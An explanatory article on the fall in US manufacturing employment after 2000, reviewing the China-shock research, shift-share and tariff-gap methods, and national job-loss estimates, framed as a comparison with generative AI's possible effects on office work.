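# US manufacturing job losses in the 2000s and the comparison with AI and office work

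## How US factory employment fell after 2000

Between 2000 and 2010 the United States lost about 5.7 million manufacturing jobs, a third of the total. Factory employment had fallen before, mostly in recessions, but some of the jobs had come back each time. After 2000 it fell much further, and in late 2026 it is still about 4.6 million below its 2000 level. Economists have argued over how much of the loss came from each of three causes: Chinese imports, machines, and American companies moving production abroad. They have also studied what happened to the workers and towns that lost the plants.

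People now revisit this episode because of generative AI, which produces text, code, images and other content and can carry out office tasks. It may give employers a cheaper source of knowledge work (work that mainly involves handling information, such as programming, accounting or customer support), much as Chinese suppliers gave retailers cheaper furniture and clothing. If the comparison holds, national employment could remain strong while particular occupations and cities do badly.

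### The number of jobs and the share of jobs

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) counts jobs with a monthly survey of employers' payrolls. It classifies workers by workplace rather than occupation, so an accountant at a car plant holds a manufacturing job, while an engineer at the same company's separate research center generally does not. By this measure, factory employment peaked in June 1979.

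| Date | Factory jobs (millions) | Share of all nonfarm jobs |
|---|---|---|
| May 1953 | 16.3 | 32% |
| June 1979 | 19.6 | 22% |
| 2000 (average) | 17.3 | 13% |
| 2010 (average) | 11.5 | 9% |
| October 2026 | 12.7 | 8% |

Manufacturing's share of US jobs has been falling since the early 1950s. It dropped by more than half between 1953 and 2000, even though the number of factory jobs rose by about a million, because employment elsewhere grew much faster. Employers outside manufacturing added some 44 million jobs between 1979 and 2000, based on the total for 2000 in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Statistical Abstract of the United States* (2012). If factories had kept all their 1979 jobs, their share would still have dropped from 22 percent to about 15 percent by 2000. It actually dropped to 13 percent. A falling share therefore does not necessarily mean that many factory workers are losing their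 jobs.

From 1983 through 2000, a period with a recession and two expansions, US manufacturing employment stayed between 16.7 and 18.1 million. It then fell from 17.3 million in July 2000 to 14.3 million in February 2004. About half of those 3 million job losses came after the recession of March to November 2001 had ended. Employment held near 14.2 million until mid-2006, then began to fall again. The US lost another 2.3 million factory jobs between December 2007, when the Great Recession began, and early 2010, when employment reached a low of 11.45 million.

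*New Perspectives on the Decline of US Manufacturing Employment* (Fort, Pierce and Schott, 2018) puts the fall in US factory employment at 12 percent over the 21 years to 2000 and 25 percent over the next 12 years. Annual BLS figures imply a steeper second fall, of about 31 percent. According to *Factors Underlying the Decline in Manufacturing Employment Since 2000*, a 2008 Congressional Budget Office brief, private employment outside manufacturing grew by only 355,000 jobs between 2000 and 2004, and then by another 7.2 million by 2007.

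The recovery has been small. Factory employment reached 12.8 million in 2019, and BLS's *The Employment Situation* (2026) gives a preliminary count of 12.68 million for October 2026, up 101,000 from a low in December 2025. Factories added another 13,000 jobs in November, according to Smith's *November Jobs Report* (2026). Even this rise is open to doubt. In *A Manufacturing Employment Recovery?*, Chinn (2026) points out that the payroll company ADP's count is essentially flat, and that the official series shows very little recovery among production and nonsupervisory workers, usually called blue-collar workers.

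### Which industries and regions lost most

Clothing and textiles lost the largest share of their jobs. According to BLS figures, employment fell 68 percent in apparel and 66 percent in textile mills over roughly the fifteen years to 2016, compared with 25 percent in manufacturing as a whole. It fell 41 percent in computers and electronics, 40 percent in furniture, and about 1 percent in food manufacturing.

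Furniture is a useful case because much of its job loss came before the Great Recession. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Statistical Abstract of the United States* (2009) lists 683,000 jobs in the industry in 2000 and 535,000 in 2007. By October 2026, the number had fallen to about 330,000, according to the BLS.

Fort and colleagues find that New England, the Mid-Atlantic and the Great Lakes states lost 2.3 million factory jobs between 1977 and 2000, while the rest of the country gained 0.8 million. Some of the lost jobs moved elsewhere in the United States. The electronics company RCA, for instance, kept moving its most labor-intensive work south and west in search of lower wages, then moved it to Mexico in the 1990s. After 2000 every region lost factory jobs. The largest percentage fall, 38 percent, was in the South Atlantic states, which run from Delaware to Florida.

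Michigan was hit especially hard, losing more than 323,000 factory jobs between 2000 and 2008, over a third of its total, according to CEPR's *Manufacturing Jobs in the Midwest*. Ohio lost 28 percent and Indiana 22 percent. Fox and Marra (2007), in *States continue to hemorrhage manufacturing jobs*, compared factory job losses with each state's total employment. Between March 2001 and late 2007, Michigan lost factory jobs equal to 5.2 percent of all its jobs, and the Carolinas also had heavy losses. Michigan's losses were in cars and the Carolinas' were in textiles and furniture, which is one reason to be wary of any single explanation.

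Most of the job losses came from whole plants closing. Fort and colleagues used Census Bureau records that track each workplace over time to break down the net loss of 6.7 million factory jobs between 1977 and 2012. Plant closures at companies that stayed in business, net of new openings, account for 63 percent. The failure of entire companies, net of new ones, accounts for 25 percent, and net job cuts at plants that stayed open account for only 12 percent. The gains and losses at these surviving plants were each much larger than the net change. Between 2000 and 2012, those that grew added 3.6 million jobs and those that shrank cut 5 million.

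### Import competition, offshoring and automation

In 1998 Drew Greenblatt bought Marlin Steel Wire Products, a Baltimore company whose workers made baskets for bagel shops by hand on 1950s equipment. By 2001 Chinese competitors had brought it close to insolvency. Greenblatt began buying automated machinery and eventually spent $5.5 million on it. Revenue, wages and employment all rose, and Marlin now exports to China and Mexico. Fort and colleagues take the story from a *Wall Street Journal* article and use it to show how hard it is to separate the effects of trade from those of technology.

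The Chinese baskets are an example of import competition, which is pressure on domestic producers from foreign goods sold in the same market, whoever makes them. The new equipment is an example of automation, the use of machines or software for tasks that workers did before. Offshoring is when a domestic firm moves part of its own production abroad, to its own plants or to suppliers. Greenblatt did not do that in this account, but he could have bought the simplest baskets from a supplier in China, automated the rest and kept design and sales in Baltimore.

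If he had, and the workforce had fallen from 100 to 50, someone looking for what set off the change would blame imports. A worker whose job went to a robot would blame automation, and one whose product line went to the supplier would blame offshoring. All three would be right, so adding up the jobs lost to each cause would count some of them twice. Job losses at rival American basket makers would be even harder to attribute, because those companies now face competition from both China and a more efficient Marlin.

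### Output and output per worker

Many arguments about factory jobs start from an identity, an equation that is true by definition:

employment = output ÷ output per worker

A factory that makes 100,000 baskets a year, at 1,000 per worker, employs 100 people. The examples below use invented numbers to show what could happen to it.

| Change at the factory | Baskets a year | Baskets per worker | Workers |
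|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| New machines, same sales | 100,000 | 2,000 | 50 |
| Imports take half the sales | 50,000 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Imports close the slower of two production lines | 60,000 | 1,200 | 50 |
| A foreign supplier takes over half the work on each basket | 100,000 | 2,000 | 50 |
| New machines, and lower prices triple sales | 300,000 | 2,000 | 150 |

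The identity holds in every row, so we can't use it to determine which row applies. New machines and offshoring produce exactly the same numbers here. Government statisticians try to distinguish them by measuring value added, which subtracts the cost of bought-in parts, but this works only if they track the prices of imported parts correctly.

Imports can also raise average productivity by closing less productive lines, which makes the causes of job losses harder to separate. Suppose that 50 workers on an old line make 800 baskets each and 50 on a newer line make 1,200 each. If imports close the old line, average output per worker rises from 1,000 baskets to 1,200, even though nobody has installed a machine or worked faster. At the original average, the remaining output would need 60 workers. A simple calculation would therefore attribute 40 of the lost jobs to lost sales and 10 to productivity,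 although imports caused all 50.

Employment can also rise when productivity does. In the last row, sales grow faster than output per worker, so the factory hires, roughly as Marlin did.

The same limits apply to the national figures. Employment in 2010 was about two-thirds of its 2000 level, so if output had been the same in both years, output per worker must have risen by half. That is arithmetic, and it would be true whether robots, imports or offshoring lay behind it. (How much factory output really grew is itself in dispute, mainly because of the way statisticians measure computers.)

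Looking at industries one by one helps a little in separating the effects of trade and automation. Fort and colleagues split manufacturing into 473 industries and found that employment and real value added both fell in 23 percent of them between 1977 and 2000, and in 52 percent between 2000 and 2007. Automation alone doesn't easily explain falling output, so this points toward trade, though weak demand could also produce it. In chemicals and transportation equipment, output rose while employment fell. Labor-saving technology is the natural explanation, but imports may also have driven out the least productive producers, as in the example of the two lines.

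### Local labor markets and the opening to China

National totals don't separate the causes of the job losses, so much of the research compares places. The usual unit is the commuting zone, a group of counties within which most residents both live and work. A county is often too small because many of the people laid off when a plant closes may live in the next county. A state is too large because a layoff at one end has little effect on the job market at the other. Commuting zones also differ in what they make, so a zone with many furniture plants may face very different pressure from imports than one with many meatpacking plants, even if both have the same share of factory workers.

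Two policy changes shaped that pressure. In October 2000 the United States granted China permanent normal trade relations, which meant the low tariffs that most US trading partners paid. China already had these tariffs, but they had to be renewed every year, and tariffs on many Chinese goods would have jumped if the United States had ever failed to renew them. That risk affected long-term decisions. In 1999, a furniture company considering whether to close a plant in North Carolina and buy from a Chinese supplier had to allow for the chance that its imports would suddenly become much more expensive. Permanent status left the tariffs unchanged but largely removed that risk.

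In 2001, China joined the World Trade Organization, which sets common trade rules for its members. Membership committed China to lowering its trade barriers and gave its exporters more secure access to other members' markets. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2025) write in *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* that these changes helped China's rise as an exporter, which also had other causes.

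Economists measure import competition by import penetration, the share of a country's purchases of a product (domestic output plus imports minus exports) that is imported. If Americans buy 100 chairs and 20 come from China, Chinese import penetration in chairs is 20 percent. Chinese import penetration across US manufacturing rose slowly in the 1990s and faster in the 2000s. The "China shock" refers to this rapid rise in imports, which was steepest from 2000 to 2007, and its effects on US workers. Autor and colleagues attribute about a quarter of the factory jobs lost in those years to the rise in imports.

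The dates fit a trade explanation well but do not rule out a technological one. Fort and colleagues show that in the early 2000s US manufacturers were also buying more computers and using electronic networks to coordinate shipments. They raise the possibility that the opening to China hastened this by putting other firms under pressure to do what Greenblatt did in Baltimore.

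## Chinese imports and the local labor markets that competed with them

In the 1990s most economists did not expect imports from poor countries to do lasting damage to particular American towns. They had studied the question closely because less-educated workers' wages were falling while trade was growing. *The China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2016) describes the consensus they had largely reached by about 2000. Economists believed that trade had done little to reduce factory employment or widen the wage gap, and that workers who lost jobs to imports could readily move to other regions. They therefore expected any harm to fall on low-skilled workers across the country, whether or not those workers made goods that competed with imports.

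Suppose imports close a furniture plant and its workers move to Atlanta to look for warehouse jobs. They compete with the warehouse workers already there, and pay for that kind of work falls slightly everywhere. The furniture town shrinks, but the people who stay are about as likely to have a job as before. On this view, trade could lower wages nationally without leaving pockets of unemployment.

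The view was reasonable at the time. Trade had grown fastest relative to rich countries' economies in the 1970s, too early to explain the rise in inequality in the 1980s. Factories were also hiring a larger proportion of skilled workers even though they had become more expensive, which suggested that new technology had increased demand for them. In 1991, low-income countries supplied only 9 percent of US manufacturing imports.

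Few people foresaw how quickly Chinese imports would grow. In June 1989 the *Wall Street Journal* predicted that Bangladesh, Thailand and Zimbabwe would be among the leading economies over the next 25 years and that China would be among the laggards. *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) reports that China supplied 0.7 percent of the manufactured goods Americans bought in 1991, 2.0 percent in 2000 and 7.9 percent in 2007, after which its share leveled off.

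China's export growth gave economists an unusually good test of how imports affect local labor markets. It came mainly from changes inside China that had little to do with how American manufacturers, such as furniture makers in Tennessee, were doing. The Chinese government turned back toward market reform in the early 1990s, foreign companies set up factories in the country, and a huge number of workers moved from farms to cities. The effects of trade agreements are often harder to isolate because trade and policy influence each other. For instance, American companies invested heavily in Mexico in the 1980s and early 1990s, then lobbied for the free trade agreement that brought in still more investment.

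### Measuring a town's exposure

In *The China Syndrome* (2013), Autor, Dorn and Hanson compared 722 commuting zones that cover the mainland United States. If Chinese imports eliminated factory jobs, zones that made the same goods as China should have lost more of these jobs than zones that made other goods. To test this, they needed a measure of exposure, meaning how strongly a shock could affect a place, industry or occupation, whether or not jobs are actually lost.

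In later work they and other economists calculate it like this:

ΔIPᵢ = Σⱼ sᵢⱼ × ΔIPⱼ

Here sᵢⱼ is industry j's share of commuting zone i's workers in 2000, and ΔIPⱼ is the rise in Chinese import penetration in that industry between 2000 and 2007. The formula multiplies the two for each industry and adds the results. The economists divide imports by 1991 spending on each industry's products because Chinese competition might already have changed spending by 2000.

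Consider two invented towns, each its own commuting zone with 10,000 workers.

| Industry | Rise in Chinese import penetration (percentage points) | Share of workers in the furniture town | Share of workers in the meatpacking town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture | 25 | 20% | 0% |
| Food | 1 | 10% | 30% |
| Shops, schools, hospitals and other services | 0 | 70% | 70% |
| **Exposure (percentage points)** | | **5.1** | **0.3** |

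The furniture town's exposure is 0.20 × 25 + 0.10 × 1 = 5.1 points, and the meatpacking town's is 0.30 × 1 = 0.3 points. Both towns have 30 percent of their workers in manufacturing, so the whole difference comes from what their factories make.

Alabama and Tennessee both relied heavily on manufacturing, but Tennessee had many furniture plants while Alabama had more heavy industry, which faced less competition from China. Across the country, the size of a commuting zone's manufacturing sector explains less than a quarter of the variation in exposure to Chinese imports. Autor and colleagues controlled for it anyway, so their main estimates compare zones with similar amounts of manufacturing but different products.

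The 2013 version of the measure is in dollars per worker. It divides the growth in each industry's imports among commuting zones in proportion to their shares of the industry's workers. Suppose furniture imports from China rise by $10 billion and the furniture town has 2,000 of the country's 500,000 furniture workers. The town's share is 0.4 percent, or $40 million, which comes to $4,000 for each of its 10,000 workers. This figure is a stand-in for the orders the town loses, since most of the imported furniture goes to stores elsewhere.

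Between 2000 and 2007, exposure rose about $1,000 more per worker in a zone at the 75th percentile than in one at the 25th. Among the 40 largest zones, San Jose, which made computer hardware, and Providence were the most exposed. Orlando, New Orleans and Washington were the least exposed.

### Separating Chinese supply from American demand

A simple comparison of import exposure and job losses would probably understate the harm imports did. Americans may buy more Chinese furniture because Chinese factories have become cheaper or better, or because a housing boom has left them with more rooms to furnish. The boom also brings orders to American plants. If Chinese factories improve during a housing boom, furniture imports rise quickly while American furniture employment holds up fairly well, so the imports seem to have done little damage.

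Autor and colleagues used an instrument, a second variable that helps isolate the part of US import growth caused by changes in China. Their instrument was Chinese exports to eight other rich countries: Australia, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Japan, New Zealand, Spain and Switzerland. An American housing boom would not by itself make Germans and Australians buy more Chinese furniture. If Chinese furniture sales surge in all these countries at about the same time, the most likely reason is that Chinese furniture makers have become more competitive.

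They recalculated each zone's exposure using these exports instead of US imports. They used the result to predict the zone's actual exposure, then related changes in employment to the predicted part only. The prediction works well because China's exports grew in much the same industries everywhere. Across 397 manufacturing industries, the correlation between import growth in the United States and in the eight countries together was 0.92.

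The instrument also uses each zone's employment shares from ten years earlier. By 2000, some furniture companies may already have cut jobs because they expected Chinese competition. Their zones would then have smaller furniture shares in 2000 and look less exposed than they were.

The instrument more than triples the estimated effect. Without it, an extra $1,000 of imports per worker is associated with a fall of 0.17 percentage points in the share of working-age people who have factory jobs. With it, the fall is 0.60 points. About a quarter of the gap seems to come from errors in the local employment data, and "The China Syndrome" attributes the rest to American demand. Readers who doubt the instrument therefore have reason to doubt the size of the effect, though the estimate without it also shows a decline.

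### When the comparison is valid

Economists call this a shift-share design. The "shifts" are the national changes in each industry, and the "shares" are the proportions of local workers in each industry. Many other studies rely on this design, and *A practical guide to shift share instruments* (Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel, 2024) uses the China shock as an example.

The furniture town may differ from the meatpacking town in other ways, such as its schools or its distance from a big city, that would have affected its job growth with or without China. One way around this problem is to assume that the local mix of industries is unrelated to anything else that changes local employment, but that is hard to believe.

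Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel showed in *Quasi-Experimental Shift-Share Research Designs* (2022) that the design can work without that assumption if the shifts are as good as random. For the China shock, this means that the industries where Chinese exports surged must not have been heading for unusual job losses or gains for other reasons. In an early draft, they also require many separate shocks, with exposure spread widely enough among them. If furniture were the only industry hit, any other bad luck in furniture towns would look like an effect of Chinese imports. With hundreds of industries, such bad luck tends to average out. Autor and colleagues think the China shock fits this version of the design better, because the size and timing of import growth varied so much between industries.

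There are at least three ways the condition could fail:

- Demand may have moved together in rich countries. Several had housing booms in the 2000s, and all of them were buying more electronics.
- American producers may have fallen behind for reasons of their own. If US furniture makers became less efficient, both Americans and Germans might have bought more from China.
- New technology may have weakened labor-intensive industries in all rich countries, leaving them open to Chinese competition. Automation would then be the deeper cause of both the imports and the job losses.

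The 2013 paper has a good answer to the objection that changes in demand, rather than Chinese competition, explain its results. Leaving out steel, flat glass and cement, which builders use heavily, changes the estimate only from 0.60 to 0.57 percentage points. Leaving out computers raises it to 0.68, and leaving out clothing, footwear and textiles lowers it to 0.51. The paper also compares China's exports with American exports to the same foreign countries, product by product. Strong German demand for furniture would raise both countries' exports, so the gap between them should reflect how competitive their producers are. This method gives a fall of 0.29 points, about half the main estimate. The fairer comparison is with the 0.45 points from a version that subtracts US exports to China from imports.

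That last method doesn't address the worry about American producers, since a weak American industry would also widen the gap. Here the authors rely mostly on how fast China was changing, citing an estimate that Chinese manufacturing productivity grew 8 percent a year between 1998 and 2007, about twice the US rate. They admit they can't rule out either of the other two explanations.

Some evidence counts against automation as the hidden cause. The authors controlled for the share of local workers in routine jobs, such as repetitive production work or bookkeeping, which are the easiest to computerize. Zones with more of these jobs did lose more factory work, but the estimated effect of imports barely changed. In their 2016 review, Autor and colleagues report almost no correlation between a zone's exposure to technology, measured this way, and its exposure to Chinese imports. A measure based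 on occupations could still miss a machine used in only one industry, such as sock making.

Another check is whether the exposed zones were already in decline. In the 1980s, zones that would later face more Chinese competition lost factory jobs at about the same rate as other zones, with any difference small enough to be due to chance. In the 1970s they did better than the others. The exposed zones were therefore not quite typical, but these results don't fit a long decline that began before China's rise. Borusyak and colleagues recommend tests of this kind, and Autor and colleagues report that the large majority of those run on the China shock have found no sign of a problem.

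### Standard errors and uneven effects

A separate criticism is that the usual methods overstate the precision of these estimates. In *Shift-Share Designs*, Adao, Kolesár and Morales repeatedly reran the analysis with random numbers in place of the industry shocks. Because the random numbers could not have affected anyone's job, a sound test should find a "significant" effect in at most 5 percent of trials. Common methods found one in up to 55 percent, depending on the outcome studied. The rate was as high as 45 percent even with standard errors that allow for links between zones in the same state, as the 2013 paper's do.

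If something other than imports hurts the furniture industry, two furniture towns in different states will both suffer, but the usual methods treat them as independent pieces of evidence.

The estimated fall in factory employment, the main result, is about six times its standard error, so it would remain significant even if the true standard error were twice as large. The estimated fall in wages is only three times its standard error and would no longer be significant after the same correction. The factory job losses therefore seem more reliable than the results for wages.

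de Chaisemartin and Lei (2021), in *More Robust Estimators for Instrumental-Variable Panel Designs*, raise a different problem. If imports did more damage in some places or periods than in others, the 2013 method does not necessarily produce a sensible average. It can give some effects a negative weight, so that a large loss in one town pulls the overall estimate toward zero or beyond. The 2013 estimates are fairly similar for the 1990s and for 2000 to 2007 taken separately, which is mildly reassuring about periods. It says little about differences between towns.

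### What happened in the exposed zones

The 2013 estimates cover 1990 to 2007. The table shows how outcomes changed over a decade for each additional $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker.

| Outcome in the commuting zone | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Working-age people with factory jobs | −0.60 percentage points |
| Working-age people with other jobs | −0.18 points (not statistically significant) |
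| Working-age people who are unemployed | +0.22 points |
| Working-age people neither working nor looking for work | +0.55 points |
| Average weekly wage | about −0.8% |
| Annual wage and salary income per working-age adult | −$549 |
| Annual government benefits per resident | +$58 |

In a zone with 100,000 working-age people, this means about 600 fewer people in factory jobs and 180 fewer in other jobs. About 220 more are unemployed, and 550 more are outside the labor force. The employment-to-population ratio, the share of working-age people who have a job, falls by almost 0.8 percentage points.

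These are relative effects, which measure how a shock changed more exposed zones compared with less exposed ones. They leave out anything that affected every zone equally, so estimating a national total from them requires further assumptions. The data also end in 2007, so they can't show whether the zones later recovered.

Few people seem to have moved away from these zones, although the old consensus held that they would. Autor and colleagues found no significant effect of import competition on the working-age population once they added their full set of controls, but the estimate is very imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a fall of about 1.5 percent to a rise of about 1.4 percent. The lower end would allow for quite a lot of moving, since only about 0.8 percent of working-age people lost employment. The large increase in people without work in these zones is better evidence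 against mass departure. Later research that followed individual workers also found little migration.

The losses were larger for people who had never been to college. Their employment-to-population ratio fell by 1.1 percentage points, compared with 0.4 points for people with at least some college. Both groups lost factory jobs at about the same rate, but those without college also lost roughly as many jobs outside manufacturing, while the others may have gained a few there. This could be because a town with fewer factory paychecks needs fewer truck drivers, builders and store clerks.

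Wages fell by about 0.8 percent outside manufacturing but did not measurably change within it. Factories may have laid off their lowest-paid workers first, which would hold up the average wage of those who remained. Outside manufacturing, former factory workers were looking for jobs at local businesses, whose customers had less to spend.

Government benefits rose by $58 per resident, which made up for only a small part of the lost income. About $8 of that was for Social Security Disability Insurance, which pays people whose health prevents them from working. Judging by the figures, about one in ten of those who lost employment began receiving it, and most people who do so stay on it until they retire or die. Spending on Trade Adjustment Assistance, the federal program meant for workers who lose their jobs to imports, rose by just 23 cents per resident. Medical benefits rose the most, by $18,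 but that estimate is too imprecise to rely on.

Trade with China also helped some American manufacturers, which could sell to Chinese customers or buy cheaper parts. The estimated loss of factory jobs falls from 0.60 percentage points to 0.45 after subtracting exports, or to 0.49 after leaving out imported parts and materials. Exports could not offset much of the loss because they were far smaller than imports. In 2007 the United States bought $330 billion of goods from China and sold it $57 billion.

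### Comparing industries by the tariffs they had risked

Pierce and Schott (2016), in *The Surprisingly Swift Decline of US Manufacturing Employment*, approached the question through US trade policy. Before Congress granted China permanent normal trade relations in October 2000, US tariffs on Chinese goods would have risen from an average of about 4 percent to 37 percent if the low rates had not been renewed. The increase would have been much larger for some goods than for others. The tariff on toys would have been 70 percent, so an importer buying a toy for $10 would have owed $7.

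The House of Representatives voted every year from 1990 to 2001 on whether to end the low tariffs. It voted to end them in 1990, 1991 and 1992, but the Senate stopped it each time. A representative of the toy company Mattel told Congress in 2000 that the risk of losing the low tariffs was probably small, but that losing them would be catastrophic for American toy companies.

Pierce and Schott measured each industry's risk by its tariff gap:

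tariff gap = tariff if renewal failed − tariff China actually paid

They then compared each industry's employment before and after the policy change to see whether industries with larger gaps lost more jobs. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effects of fixed differences between industries and of any shock, such as a recession, that affected all of them equally.

The middle half of industries had gaps between 23 and 40 points. The main estimate implies that raising an industry's gap from 23 to 40 points would lower its employment after 2000 by about 8 percent. The average industry, weighted by employment, lost about 14 percent of its jobs compared with a hypothetical industry with no gap.

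This design has a big advantage because most of the variation in the gap comes from tariffs that Congress set in 1930, under the Smoot-Hawley Tariff Act. Congress could not have based those tariffs on what would happen to factory employment in 2001.

High-gap industries could still have been vulnerable for other reasons. For example, they tended to use less machinery per worker, and labor-intensive industries might have lost jobs anyway. Pierce and Schott controlled for this and for several other changes from the same period, including the end of the technology boom, the removal of quotas on clothing and textiles, and changes in China's own trade policies. With all these controls, the estimate shrinks by about a third but remains statistically significant. Because it shrinks this much, it might shrink further with better data.

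Two other results support the policy explanation. An industry's tariff gap had no significant relationship with its employment in the 1990s, but one appeared after 2001 and grew steadily stronger. Pierce and Schott also looked at the European Union, which had given China secure low tariffs in 1980. Industries with large American tariff gaps did no worse than others there after 2000, whereas a worldwide decline in those industries would have hurt them in Europe too.

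### Whether the two designs agree

Under both designs, American manufacturers that faced more Chinese competition cut more jobs. Because the designs have different weaknesses, their agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone. For instance, a housing boom shared by rich countries could bias the estimates of Autor and colleagues, but it is very unlikely to have followed the pattern of tariffs set in 1930.

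The two estimates are hard to compare because one measures how an extra $1,000 of imports per worker affects a local population, while the other measures how a tariff threat affects an industry's employment. Adding them together would count some jobs twice, since both include jobs lost to the same imports.

Chinese exports to Germany and Australia also surged, probably because China was becoming more competitive everywhere. The change in American policy likely brought additional imports to the United States in the industries where the threat had been greatest, so the European result need not conflict with the 2013 instrument. In their review, Autor and colleagues describe similar local losses of factory jobs to Chinese competition in Norway and Spain. German regions also lost jobs to Chinese imports, but gained roughly as many from exports to China.

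The timing also suggests that the policy explains only part of the job losses. Autor and colleagues find that Chinese imports were already reducing factory employment in exposed zones in the 1990s, when the tariff threat was still in place. Their estimate of the effect per $1,000 of added imports per worker is no larger after 2000, but imports grew much faster.

Pierce and Schott found that after the policy change, imports from China rose most in the products with the largest tariff gaps, and so did the number of American companies trading with related firms in China, which suggests that some of these companies were moving their own production there. They also found that American plants that survived in the affected industries came to use more machinery and other capital per worker. Some of the jobs lost because of the policy were therefore probably lost through offshoring or automation.

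## How many jobs Chinese imports cost the country as a whole

Towns that competed with China lost jobs compared with other towns, but that difference doesn't show how many jobs the country lost. Suppose Chinese imports leave the furniture town ten jobs worse off than the meatpacking town. Each row below shows one way this could happen. The numbers are changes from what employment would have been without the imports.

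| What happens | Furniture town | Meatpacking town | Gap between the towns | Both towns together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both towns lose jobs | −12 | −2 | 10 | −14 |
| Jobs move between towns | −5 | +5 | 10 | 0 |
| One town gains more than the other loses | −2 | +8 | 10 | +6 |

In the first row, the meatpacking town has a sawmill that sold lumber to the furniture plants. In the second, families save money on furniture and spend it on meat. In the third, the meatpackers also buy cheap Chinese equipment and expand, while some furniture workers find jobs in a warehouse that handles imports.

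The relative effect is ten jobs in every row, but the aggregate effect ranges from a loss of 14 to a gain of 6. Economists often convert the relative effect into a national total by assuming that imports had no effect on a place with no exposure, which here would mean a loss of ten jobs. Comparing industries instead of towns raises the same problem.

### Direct losses, suppliers and local spillovers

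*Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2016) estimates that Chinese competition eliminated 2.0 to 2.4 million US jobs between 1999 and 2011. This best-known national total includes jobs outside manufacturing, so dividing it by the number of factory jobs lost gives a misleading figure for the share of factory losses due to Chinese imports.

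They began with direct losses in 392 manufacturing industries. Each additional percentage point of Chinese import penetration lowered an industry's employment by about 1.3 percent. They again used China's exports to other rich countries as an instrument, and they attributed only 56 percent of the growth in imports to changes in China. The formula for each industry is roughly:

jobs lost = employment in 2011 × (e^(1.30 × 0.56 × rise in import penetration) − 1)

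For an industry with 100,000 workers in 2011 and a 10-point rise in import penetration (entered as 0.10), the formula gives about 7,550 lost jobs. Across all industries the total is 560,000, about a tenth of the 5.8 million factory jobs lost over the period in the paper's data.

Acemoglu and colleagues next added losses at suppliers. When a furniture plant closes, sawmills and screw makers lose orders, and so do the companies that supply them. Some of these suppliers are outside manufacturing, such as iron ore mines, which sold 83 percent of their output to manufacturers. The researchers traced these links through the whole economy using a 1992 government table of what each industry buys from the others. The total rose to 985,000 jobs in manufacturing and 994,000 elsewhere, or 1.98 million altogether.

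The job-loss estimates left out the effects on business customers. A manufacturer that buys Chinese parts might save money and hire, or it might suffer when a specialized American supplier closes. The estimates for customers were too imprecise to show which effect was larger. This gap is important because cheaper parts are one of the main ways imports could create jobs.

Comparing industries also misses two effects of layoffs. Some workers find jobs in other industries, which reduces the total loss, while families with less income spend less at local businesses, which adds to it. To capture both, Acemoglu and colleagues compared the 722 commuting zones. They found that each point of exposure lowered the share of working-age people with jobs by 1.7 percentage points. Almost all of the decline was in industries that competed with China or supplied those that did, and other local industries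 showed no net change. Scaled up to the country, this comes to 2.37 million jobs.

The 1.98 million and the 2.37 million are estimates of largely the same losses, so adding them would count most of those jobs twice. The higher figure is also less certain than it looks, because the margin of error on the result for other local industries is wide enough that they could have offset about two-thirds of the loss or increased it by about two-thirds.

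Acemoglu and colleagues consider both figures conservative because they omit the harm that a fall in spending in one town does to businesses elsewhere. But they acknowledge in a footnote that an industry's decline in one place may help industries elsewhere expand. Their figures are minimums only if the unmeasured losses are larger than the unmeasured gains, and the evidence for that comes from inside commuting zones.

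The estimate also depends on which industries are compared. When they compared industries only with others in the same broad sector, such as dresses with blouses, estimated job losses, including those at suppliers, fell from 1.98 million to 1.27 million. They argue that this is too low, since a blouse maker may cut jobs after seeing what happened to dressmakers. That is plausible, but the narrower comparison also removes the effect of any other problem that hit the whole clothing industry.

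### Where the 59.3 percent figure comes from

Some accounts give China a much larger role. *‘The gains will be substantial’* (Rogelberg 2026), a *Fortune* article comparing AI with the China shock, attributes 59.3 percent of all US manufacturing job losses between 2001 and 2019 to China and gives a figure of "about 4 million jobs." SCCEI's *The China Shock and Its Enduring Effects*, a Stanford research brief, also describes the 59.3 percent as a share of all manufacturing job losses.

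It comes from the working paper version of Autor, Dorn and Hanson's *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021), which calculates it like this:

1.79 × 0.89 = 1.59 percentage points

1.59 ÷ 2.68 = 59.3 percent

The share of working-age people with factory jobs fell by an estimated 1.79 percentage points for each point of exposure to Chinese imports. Exposure rose by an average of 0.89 points per decade, and the share actually fell by 2.68 percentage points.

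The figure therefore describes a fall in the share of working-age people with factory jobs, not a number of lost jobs. If a town with 100 working-age people and 10 factory jobs grows to 115 working-age people, the share falls from 10 percent to 8.7 percent even if no one is laid off. The "4 million jobs" is also confusing, because factory employment fell by about 4.5 million in total between 2000 and 2019, and 59.3 percent of that would be about 2.7 million.

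The calculation assumes that Chinese imports had no effect on factory employment in places with no exposure, and that China caused all the growth in imports. Applying the 56 percent from the 2016 paper would reduce the result to about 33 percent, but this adjustment is rough because the two papers use different data. Even if both assumptions hold, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 38 to 81 percent.

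Autor and colleagues got 50.9 percent using household surveys, and they revised the main figure to 55 percent in the published paper. They now attribute a quarter of lost factory jobs to China, but that estimate covers only 2000 to 2007. The 59.3 percent figure is a real result, but it is a poor estimate of how many factory jobs the country lost to China.

### Factories that became offices and warehouses

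Bloom, Handley and colleagues (2024) found in *The China Shock Revisited* that areas exposed to Chinese imports gained, on average, about as many service jobs as they lost factory jobs. They used confidential Census Bureau records for 1997 to 2007, which cover almost every private workplace outside farming. The records link each workplace to the company that owns it, so the researchers could see whether a company that cut factory jobs was also hiring elsewhere.

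Most of the factory jobs lost to Chinese competition were at companies that were expanding in services at the same time, though not always in the same area. About 40 percent of the losses came from workplaces that stayed open but changed their main activity from manufacturing to work such as research, management or wholesale trade.

Suppose a furniture plant with 200 workers starts buying its furniture from China and becomes a design and distribution center with 120 workers. Official statistics record a loss of 200 factory jobs and a gain of 120 service jobs, a net loss of 80 jobs for the town. The company may have replaced some of the furniture workers with designers, so fewer than 120 of them may have kept their jobs.

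About three-quarters of the gains in service jobs were at companies with more than 1,000 workers, and nearly all were at workplaces that paid well for their industry.

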